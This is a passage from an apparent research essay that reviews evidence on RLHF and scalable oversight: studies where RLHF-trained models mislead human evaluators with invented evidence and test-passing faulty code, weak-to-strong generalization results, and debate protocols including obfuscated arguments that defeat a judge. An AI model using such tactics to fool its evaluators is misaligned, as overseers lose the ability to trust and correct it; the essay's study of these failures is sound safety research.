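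After training, evaluators approved of the outputs more often in all three settings, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the Chatbot Arena setting, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The evaluators also became worse at their job:

| Setting | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Incorrect outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
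|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar verdicts | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

If these mistakes were independent, the rise in programming would multiply the number of verdicts needed by 22, and the rise in the Chatbot Arena setting would multiply it by 27. With the other reward model, no number of verdicts would be enough.

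The evaluators were still trying, and spent 558 seconds on the trained model's programs compared with 540 on the original model's. But the trained model wrote less readable code, and its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of. In the reading task, it invented more convincing evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

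This no longer looks like good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original code cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the model, leaving too little text to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never received the story. When they reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

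Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with complete stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators don't have time to check long passages either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they tested a corrected version of only one of the three settings. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is.

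The error rates in the table are therefore poor evidence about RLHF as developers practice it. They are also not evidence about tasks beyond human evaluation, because people with no time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions. But the mistake in the code produced something close to what premise 4 describes, an evaluator with no information about which answer is right. In the original run, the model became more persuasive but no more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues used the newer model but hid the stories again, it did not learn to exploit the reward model, but its accuracy stayed close to chance. In both cases the missing information prevented the model from learning to be correct, and other details of the setup determined whether it also learned to mislead.

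### Letting the model generalize

The most important objection to premise 4 is that people may only need to judge the outputs they can evaluate, because the model could generalize from those judgments to the rest. RLHF already relies on generalization, since InstructGPT's reward model scored outputs that no contractor had seen. If this generalization extended from easy tasks to tasks beyond human evaluation, human judgment would still work for those tasks, and a developer could keep the principle.

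Burns and colleagues explain why this might happen. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The evaluator then only has to indicate that the model should report this, rather than teach it how to tell. A rough indication might be enough.

No superhuman model was available to test this on, so they let a weak model stand in for people and a strong model for the superhuman system. They first trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the strong model on those labels. For comparison, they trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers, as a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

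PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where each term is a test score. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that merely copies its supervisor recovers nothing.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

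- On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. An extra training term that rewarded the student for trusting its own confident answers helped a great deal. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.
- On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker, and almost nothing when it was much weaker.
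- On reward modeling, with the comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

The last result matters most for premise 4, because the reward model has to stand in for human judgment in RLHF. Burns and colleagues improved it by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student on the answers without preference labels. They reached 30% to 40% by also stopping training at the best moment, but finding that moment required the correct answers, so a developer could not do this on a task that nobody can judge. They concluded that RLHF without further work will probably scale poorly to superhuman models and that "qualitatively new techniques" are necessary.

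In these experiments the supervisor labeled every example, including those too hard for it, whereas the objection supposes that people would leave those out. Burns and colleagues also tested that case on some of the language tasks, by training models only on easy examples with correct labels. Large models often did well on the hard examples, though generally not as well as when the training included harder ones. This is encouraging, but "hard" meant hard for a smaller model, and the researchers had the correct answers to check the results against.

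### Mistakes that a student can copy

Burns and colleagues trained the strong model, the student, to reproduce its supervisor's labels, but surprisingly it did not reproduce the mistakes as well. They expect that with unlimited data it would have, reducing recovery to zero. On reward modeling, when the supervisor was much weaker, students often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. More labels help when mistakes are independent, but here they gave the student more opportunity to learn the supervisor's errors.

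Later theoretical work broadly supports this. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews earlier results in which students outperform their supervisors because they cannot fit the supervisors' mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, such as stopping training before the student fully learns the errors. For the same reason, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) advises against training too long on weak labels. It also finds that the supervisor has to be fairly good.

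The effect of a supervisor's mistakes therefore depends on how easily the student can learn them. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Students largely ignored random errors. But when the errors came from a simpler classifier that the student could imitate exactly, the student barely improved on its supervisor. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into the prompt, so that the student only had to repeat it. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and the extra training term raised it to only 4.6%.

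This weakens the analogy between weak models and people. The strong models in the main experiments had little practice at predicting what a weak model would say, and the largest copied its errors least. Future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think. A model that learns what a person would approve of will match its training labels perfectly, including the labels that people get wrong, where a model that learns what is actually good will seem to make errors.

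Burns and colleagues note that their results may also be too optimistic because the strong models had read human text that probably covered many of the tasks, whereas no text contains examples of superhuman judgment. They addressed this in part with an image experiment. The students had learned from pictures without labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, closing 41.5% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. So a model can sometimes draw on knowledge it has never seen anyone express, at least when recognizing objects.

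Several supervisors may be better than one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) first trains the student on examples where several weak models agree, and then has it learn how much weight to give each of them. The student usually gave the most weight to the best one, even though it had no information about which one that was. But agreement is a useful guide only if the supervisors have different weaknesses, because supervisors that share a weakness will also agree on wrong answers.

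The best recent test of reward models is less encouraging. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students with 8 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 2 billion, then tested the students on the same kind of data and on other datasets about the same quality, such as helpfulness. After training on one harmlessness dataset, a student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on that dataset but by only 0.52 on another. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling on familiar data, a figure that can arise when that gap is very small, but its transfer score on another dataset was negative.

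Le and colleagues got better transfer by penalizing students whose internal representations drifted too far from what they had learned in pretraining. This version came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one such student did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset. All the datasets consisted of ordinary conversations that people can judge. Moving from these to tasks that people can't evaluate may well be a larger step, and nobody could measure the drop in performance in the same way.

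*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* responds to the hope of generalization mainly by arguing that developers may be unable to check for it. Suppose developers want a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill transfers, but if they cannot tell a good experiment from a bad one, they cannot check whether it has. The paper proposes two solutions: a theory that reliably predicts how models generalize, or better ways for people to evaluate the hard task itself. Current theory cannot yet make such predictions reliably. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), for example, explains how a student can learn a reward from a weaker model, but it assumes that pretraining has already taught the student the relevant features. Whether a superhuman system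 has learned those features is part of what people want to find out.

This reply does not show that generalization will fail. Developers might train a system on easy tasks and get one that judges hard tasks very well, but be unable to confirm that it does. The principle would then be working, but the design would not be normal in Vincenti's sense, because developers would have no good reason to expect it to work.

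### Whether the expected failure is a presumptive anomaly

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. People who are wrong 45% of the time cannot reliably tell good outputs from bad ones, but RLHF can still work with their judgments if their mistakes are independent. It can also work despite shared mistakes that someone can identify, such as a weakness for flattery. It fails if the judgments contain no information, or if most people are wrong in the same way without anyone knowing, unless the model happens to generalize well anyway. Tasks beyond human evaluation seem especially likely to produce undetected shared mistakes, because finding them normally takes a better judge. But the definition of these tasks does not guarantee such mistakes.

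A presumptive anomaly in Constant's sense requires only a scientific prediction that the technology will work badly, which is less than premise 4 requires. The case against human judgment has the right form, since RLHF works well on most of today's tasks and the worry concerns systems that do not exist yet. Some of the science is also firm, since the arithmetic of independent errors is elementary and Shapira and colleagues prove that optimization amplifies whatever the reward favors.

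We have no way to calculate when human evaluation will run into trouble. An engineer in 1929 could calculate how fast a propeller's tips would move on an unbuilt airplane, but no formula gives the error rate of human evaluators, or the overlap between their mistakes, from the abilities of a future system. Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. Burns and colleagues found that, with a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the performance gap in chess and more of it on the language tasks. They list extrapolation to much larger models as an open question.

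The expected failure of human judgment is therefore a presumptive anomaly only in a weak sense. A well-understood mechanism could cause the failure, and there are good reasons to think that superhuman systems will create the conditions for it. That justifies looking for an alternative, as Whittle did while propellers still worked well, but we can't infer from it which tasks will be affected or how capable a system has to be before they are.

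## How scalable oversight works, and whether it is a new principle

Whittle considered rockets, a ducted fan and other schemes before he settled on an engine that needed no propeller. The corresponding candidates in alignment are called scalable oversight methods, and they are meant to let weaker evaluators supervise systems that outperform them on the task. Researchers published the three best-known methods (debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling) between May and November 2018, more than three years before InstructGPT. People take part in all three but do different things in each, and what they do determines whether a method extends the operational principle of RLHF or replaces it.

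### From too little time to too little ability

"Scalable oversight" first referred to a more modest problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose designers want users to be happy with the office even after inspecting it for a few hours. Such an inspection takes too long to repeat for every training example, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. If it learns only from these, it might hide a mess under the rug. It might also throw away a stray phone along with the candy wrappers, because its designers can't keep asking everyone in the building whether they have lost something.

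Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the robot its true score only some of the time, for instance on a random 10% of its attempts, and letting it learn which easily measured signals predict that score. People can judge any single output in this setup, but they can't judge all of them. By this definition RLHF is a form of scalable oversight, because its reward model learns from tens of thousands of human rankings and can then score any number of outputs.

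According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), once an AI is intelligent enough, people may be unable to tell whether it is acting in their interest or deceiving them, and oversight becomes more a matter of safety than of saving effort. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues defined scalable oversight in terms of this inability in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

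Both definitions state a purpose and mention no parts. "Scalable oversight" is like "telling the time", which sundials and pendulum clocks do in different ways. Scalable oversight has no operational principle of its own, so one has to look at each method separately.

### Judging with help: recursive reward modeling

The method closest to RLHF is recursive reward modeling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Recursive reward modeling uses this difference repeatedly, rather than once as RLHF does.

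Suppose a city wants an AI system to design bridges, but its officials can't judge a bridge design. They might still be able to judge smaller pieces of work, such as whether a cost estimate leaves anything out or a summary of a load test matches the data. They first train agents for those tasks with ordinary human feedback. Then they use the agents' reports to compare whole designs, fit a reward model to their comparisons, and use that model to train the design agent. The design agent can then help them evaluate something bigger, such as a plan for the whole road network.

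Bowman and colleagues describe a simple version with two models. People train the first with RLHF while the second writes critiques of its outputs, and they train the critic with RLHF too.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that each agent in the chain depends on the ones before it. As a rough illustration, if each level passed on a correct verdict 98% of the time and later levels never repaired a mistake, only about 82% of verdicts (0.98¹⁰) would be right after ten levels. The survey adds that people would need tools for looking inside both the reward model and the agent to prevent deceptive behavior that the feedback doesn't reveal.

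Leike and colleagues mention an exception to their assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it. If the question is whether a bridge is safe and the agent answers "yes", checking the answer takes as much work as answering the question. They suggest that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. That helps only if bad explanations look worse than good ones, which may not be true on tasks that humans can't evaluate.

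### Splitting questions: iterated amplification

On some tasks people can't give a useful training signal even with help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of economic policy. Someone might be able to judge a decision by watching growth over several years, but a model would learn very slowly from such feedback. The paper's method, iterated amplification, relies instead on people's ability to split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers.

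A person who wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, but has no time to read it, can ask about the risks in each chapter and compare the answers. Whoever answers for a chapter can ask about each of its pages.

In training, a person receives a question and asks copies of the model several subquestions. The person writes an answer based on the replies, and the model learns to predict this answer from the original question alone. At first the model's replies are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to copy those answers. Once the model can answer easy questions, the person can use its replies to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. The model has better answers to imitate as long as the person and several copies of the model do better together than one copy does alone.

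If all goes well, the finished model approximates the work of an enormous team. With three subquestions to each question and ten levels of delegation, the team would have 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ members, or 88,573. Nobody has to assemble this team, because the person splits questions only one level at a time and the model has already learned to do the rest. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they choose subquestions and combine answers, and this second model produces the training data. The finished model answers questions directly and may use a method unrelated to how people split them up.

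In the basic version, people show how to break questions into parts and combine the answers, but they don't score anything. Christiano and colleagues argue that these demonstrations are the model's only source for what counts as a good answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person also inspects the model periodically as it changes, with the model's help.

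The method therefore needs questions that people can split into smaller ones. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a handwritten program, so they tested the training procedure but not people's ability to split up real problems.

### Catching lies: debate

In amplification, someone has to think of the right subquestions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give that job to an opponent. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a set limit. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

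Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's new passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches in Bali or the weather in Alaska. If there were ten possible choices for each statement, a debate of six statements could go a million ways, and the judge sees only one of them. That one debate is still evidence about the others, because a strong debater would have chosen a better reply at any step where one was available.

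Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth. They write that whether it holds for a given kind of question is an empirical matter.

An example with sums shows how little the judge may have to do. An office has 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to look at one. Alice says they add up to $51,900. Bob can add up any set of receipts, so he knows the true total is $51,200. Alice must state a subtotal for each half of the pile. She says $25,700 for the first half, which is correct, and $26,200 for the second, which should be $25,500. She could have chosen different subtotals, but at least one has to be wrong because they add up to a wrong total. Bob picks out the second half, and Alice must then split it in two and give a subtotal for each part.

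| Step | Receipts in the half that Bob names | Alice's subtotal | True subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | $26,200 | $25,500 |
| 2 | 256 | $13,300 | $12,600 |
| 3 | 128 | $7,050 | $6,350 |
| 4 | 64 | $3,850 | $3,150 |
| 5 | 32 | $2,300 | $1,600 |
| 6 | 16 | $1,480 | $780 |
| 7 | 8 | $1,100 | $400 |
| 8 | 4 | $890 | $190 |
| 9 | 2 | $790 | $90 |
| 10 | 1 | $748 | $48 |

After ten steps they disagree about a single receipt. The judge sees that it says $48 and declares Bob the winner. Besides reading that receipt, the judge only had to check ten times that two subtotals added up to the amount in dispute. Adding up the whole pile would have taken 1,023 additions. The difference grows with the size of the pile, since a million receipts would take only 20 steps.

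If Alice's total had been right, she could have given correct subtotals at every step. Bob would have had to dispute a correct subtotal each time, and the last receipt would have proved Alice right. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count the prime numbers below a very large number. The judge only has to check a few sums and test whether one number is prime.

### What the theory proves

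Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program to find out how much a debate could settle in principle. The number of steps such a program takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

The program can solve problems in the class P by itself. If it only has to check answers that someone else has found, it can handle the class NP, which includes all of P and, most computer scientists believe, many more problems. For example, it is easy to check that a route through 50 towns is under 1,000 kilometers. Irving and colleagues compare P to training on demonstrations and NP to training on judgments of outputs.

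The claim that no shorter route exists has no such simple check, but with a debate it becomes easy to judge. Alice presents her route, and Bob wins if he can present a shorter one. In symbols, Alice has a winning strategy if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

where q is the question, x Alice's statement, y Bob's reply, and H the judge's verdict that Alice has won. The formula means that there is a statement x that wins for Alice whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate lets the judge decide every question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly.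 Amplification reaches the same class in theory, by splitting questions to a polynomial depth.

The theorem makes the generous assumptions that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without mistakes. It does not establish whether training would ever produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and list several ways real debates might fall short of it. Human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and may lose track of a long debate even if each statement in it is easy to check.

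Judges may also have to evaluate statements full of words they don't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. The debaters narrow their dispute to whether a certain "free functor" is unique, given that it is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor" and that both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. Someone who has never heard of any of these can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this kind of reasoning, and they say that only experiments can show whether people are good at it.

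Debates about simulations with random events have a different difficulty. Alice can pick a series of accidents that are each quite plausible but together very unlikely. Bob can't win by narrowing the dispute to one step, because no single step is a lie.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the debate about the receipts because he always knew which half was wrong. If he had known only that the total was wrong, he would have had to guess at every step and would have reached the false receipt in one debate out of 1,024.

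This can happen even to a very capable debater. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example by the researcher Beth Barnes. A quick test shows that the product of two prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, is not prime. The test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice, one of the debaters, claims that the product is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that one of her statements is false, but neither can tell which.

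Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice can lie with almost no effort, but refuting the lie takes more computation than Bob can do. With prime numbers, the judge could run the quick test too, but most questions have no such test. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power, so he could find the factors.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that in a different kind of debate the honest side can win with a limited amount of computation. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. Much of the appeal of debate was that it avoided this work. For a large software change, the debaters would have to document why every part works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance.

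Prover-estimator debate still narrows the dispute to one subclaim at a time, but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, the judge marks the remaining subclaim as true (1) or false (0). Alice gains the difference between this number and Bob's probability if she was right about the direction of his error, and loses it if she was wrong. In earlier rounds, she can gain in the same way by showing that Bob's probability for a claim doesn't fit the ones he later gives for its parts.

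Suppose Alice has divided the possible factors into four ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each statement of the form "there is no factor in this range" a probability of 75%. If the debate ends there and Alice says that 75% is too low for one of them, she has a 75% chance of gaining 0.25 and a 25% chance of losing 0.75, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says that 75% is too high. Bob also states probabilities for combinations of subclaims, so he can add that the four statements can't all be true.

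So Bob only has to give probabilities that Alice can't improve on, and no longer has to find the flaw. Similarly, a code reviewer often can't find the bug, but can tell which parts of a program are likely to contain one, and can refuse to approve the program until its author has tested them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always do this with computing effort comparable to Alice's, as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts. Their bound on his effort contains the factor q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts. This factor is 16,384 for four parts and more than 10 billion for ten.

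### The price of caution

The new rules make it harder for Alice to win when she is right, because Bob can resist a good argument by doubting many of its subclaims a little. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

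Suppose that 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority support it. Her claim fails if 50 of those 200 are wrong. If the 50 are chosen at random, each of the 200 has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. Making her conclusion certainly wrong therefore takes an ε of 1/4, and ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 steps is far less stable, because one wrong step ruins it. If each step is equally likely to be the wrong one, each has only a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

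An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a stable argument. If all her arguments are unstable, she loses even though she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish her from a liar. The protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability, so instability can make the method reject true claims but doesn't make it accept false ones. Stability also affects training, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is about a thousand debates if ρ is 4, and 10 billion if ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as proofs in Lean and debate only the rest.

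The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the mistake. The corrected theorem still assumes that the judge's verdict in the last round is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors by human judges to future work, although these errors do the most damage to RLHF.

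### What a protocol needs from the question

Debate and the other methods rely heavily on people being able to judge the parts of a question. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* sets two conditions for protocols that split up research tasks people judge badly. The first is that people must find each part easier to judge correctly than the whole. The original proposals make the stronger assumption that a person can give a clear and correct verdict on every part. But some parts of a safety assessment are themselves matters of judgment, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a more capable one. Experts may well disagree about this, and if they misjudge it, every conclusion that rests on the experiment is in doubt.

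The second condition is that the protocol must combine the parts correctly. With receipts this is addition. In a safety assessment the parts are probabilities, and they are often connected, as when ten papers rely on the same doubtful assumption. The paper argues that existing protocols don't handle such connections satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate partly handles them, because Bob can say which subclaims are likely to be wrong together. But the main claim still has to follow by a fixed rule from subclaims that are either true or false, and it is hard to see what that rule would be for a large and varied body of evidence.

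Even if a protocol seems to meet both conditions, people can't simply check its results against their own verdicts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore raises the question of what an overseer should do if a system trained this way appears to be misbehaving. The system may be misbehaving, or it may be doing the right thing for reasons the overseer can't follow.

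### Extended or replaced

These methods arguably extend the principle of RLHF, because people still judge and the training still depends on their verdicts. Similarly, a jury that hears expert witnesses from both sides still judges the case, even though it could never have found the evidence itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe all three methods as ways of amplifying the signal from human judgment, and Bowman and colleagues expect scalable oversight to build on methods like RLHF. Much of the machinery would also stay the same. Irving and colleagues suggest fitting a reward model to human verdicts on debates, so that people have to judge only a few of them.

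The case for calling debate a replacement is that it seems to rely mostly on competition between the debaters, with a person as only one possible kind of judge. In the example with the receipts, the judge checked a few sums and read one receipt, and a simple program could have read the receipt just as well. Without Bob, a judge who picked a receipt at random would have exposed Alice's lie only once in 1,024 times. Irving and colleagues even regard AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as an example of debate in which the rules of Go take the place of the human judge.

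The two methods also stop working under different conditions. RLHF relies on people's ability to recognize a good output, while debate relies on an honest debater's advantage over a dishonest one of about the same strength. If an argument has a flaw that nobody can locate, the original form of debate fails even if the judge can assess every step perfectly. It may also fail if Alice is much stronger than Bob. RLHF has no counterpart to either problem. By Arthur's criterion, debate has a new base principle because a different effect now serves the same purpose.

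In RLHF, the human evaluator both looks for flaws in an output and decides whether they are real. Debate gives the search for flaws to the opponent and leaves the decision to the judge. Watt similarly divided the work of Newcomen's cylinder by moving condensation to a separate condenser. Whether either change counts as a new principle depends on how specifically the principle is described.

Recursive reward modeling is easier to classify because it relies on the same effect as RLHF, applied several times, and people still compare outputs, but with better information. Iterated amplification differs most from RLHF in what people do, since in its basic form they don't evaluate outputs at all. The table applies the narrow and broad formulations of the principle to each method.

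| Method | What people do | Narrow: people score outputs | Broad: a competent judge scores outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling | Score outputs with help from trained agents | Extended | Extended |
| Iterated amplification | Split questions and combine answers | Replaced | Extended if the person and the copies score outputs together, replaced if the model only imitates their answers |
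| Debate | Decide who won an argument about an output | Replaced | Extended, with the judge and the debaters together as the competent judge |

It is unclear whether debate fits the middle formulation, on which people set a standard and check that the evaluator applies it. People would still set the standard by writing the judge's instructions, but they would also have to check that the winning side is usually right. On tasks beyond human evaluation, they could do this only indirectly, for instance by relying on a theorem or on results from questions with known answers.

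Under the narrow formulation, debate and basic amplification are examples of the change of principle that the argument predicts for superhuman systems. If either worked, aligning such systems would be radical design by Arthur's test, but developers would know of a principle that could replace human scoring where it fails. Under the broad formulation, the principle would stay the same, and premise 4 would be true only if no protocol could produce a competent judge for the relevant tasks. Defending that version of the premise would require showing that the obfuscated arguments problem, or the problem of connected evidence, has no solution for those tasks. Nobody has shown this so far, and prover-estimator debate partly solves the obfuscated arguments problem.

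## What experiments show about scalable oversight

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling started out as descriptions of how oversight could work. They can't count as principles in use until someone shows that they help real judges supervise real models. The gas turbine went through a similar stage: John Barber's 1791 patent explained how it works, but for more than a century nobody had parts efficient enough to keep one running.

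Scalable oversight methods are hard to test. They are meant for tasks on which people can't tell good outputs from bad ones, but researchers can't check whether a judge was right unless they know the answer themselves.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into an experimental design called sandwiching, so named because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand the task but can't do it reliably. They work with a model that is better at it but still makes mistakes, and try to get answers they have good reason to trust. The experts aren't allowed to help them and only grade the result at the end.

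Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has read far more medical research than any doctor, but it has also read outdated research and uninformed social media posts. Can people with no medical training get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature?

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of practice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories about 5,000 words long. For QuALITY, participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, while the model had the whole text. Each question in both sets had four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

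| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either alone. Participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option in a fresh conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. For the stories, they asked the model for quotations and then searched the text for them.

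The experiment was easier than the situation it was meant to model, because participants saw the correct answer after every question and could learn which of their strategies worked. Participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the four participants' combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant in each group who had done far better alone than the model did, because they wanted to test non-experts. They did not think that chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable systems.

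### Debates about a hidden text

Much of the early work on debate also used QuALITY. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes a setup in which the debaters have read the story and the judge has not. The judge picks one of two answers, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Debaters can show the judge certified quotations from the story. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Consultancy represents RLHF because the judge hears only from the system whose answer is in question.

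In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), strong language models debated questions about a story that the judges, who were weaker models or people, could not read. Without a debate, the model judges were right 48% of the time and the human judges 60%. After a debate, these figures rose to 76% and 88%. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is reassuring because more persuasive debaters might also have been better at defending wrong answers.

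Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind then tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The tasks included mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and all the judges were language models. On the many tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, and judges who heard a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question without one. Debate could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

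Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. When the story is hidden from the judge, debaters supply evidence that the judge lacks, and some of the benefit comes from finding that evidence, not from checking it better. If the question is whether a character boarded a ship, an honest debater can quote the sentence in which she does, and the judge only needs to read it. A dishonest debater can't quote a sentence that isn't in the story. In a mathematical proof, the judge already has every line but can't tell which one is wrong, and an objection to a step may be as hard to assess as the step itself.

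Experiments with a hidden text provide little evidence about premise 3, because a person who hasn't read a story lacks information they could get in half an hour. On a task beyond human evaluation, people would have all the information and still not know which output was better.

### Measuring the gap

How well oversight works should depend on how much stronger the overseen system is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

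1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of games, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%. Each language model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena and two further ratings in each of four games, one as overseer and one as opponent. Comparing the general rating with the other two showed how much a gain in general ability helped each side.

| Game | The overseer's job | Success at a general gap of 400 points | As models got stronger |
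|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the secret killer among the players | 13.5% | Detection improved faster than deception |
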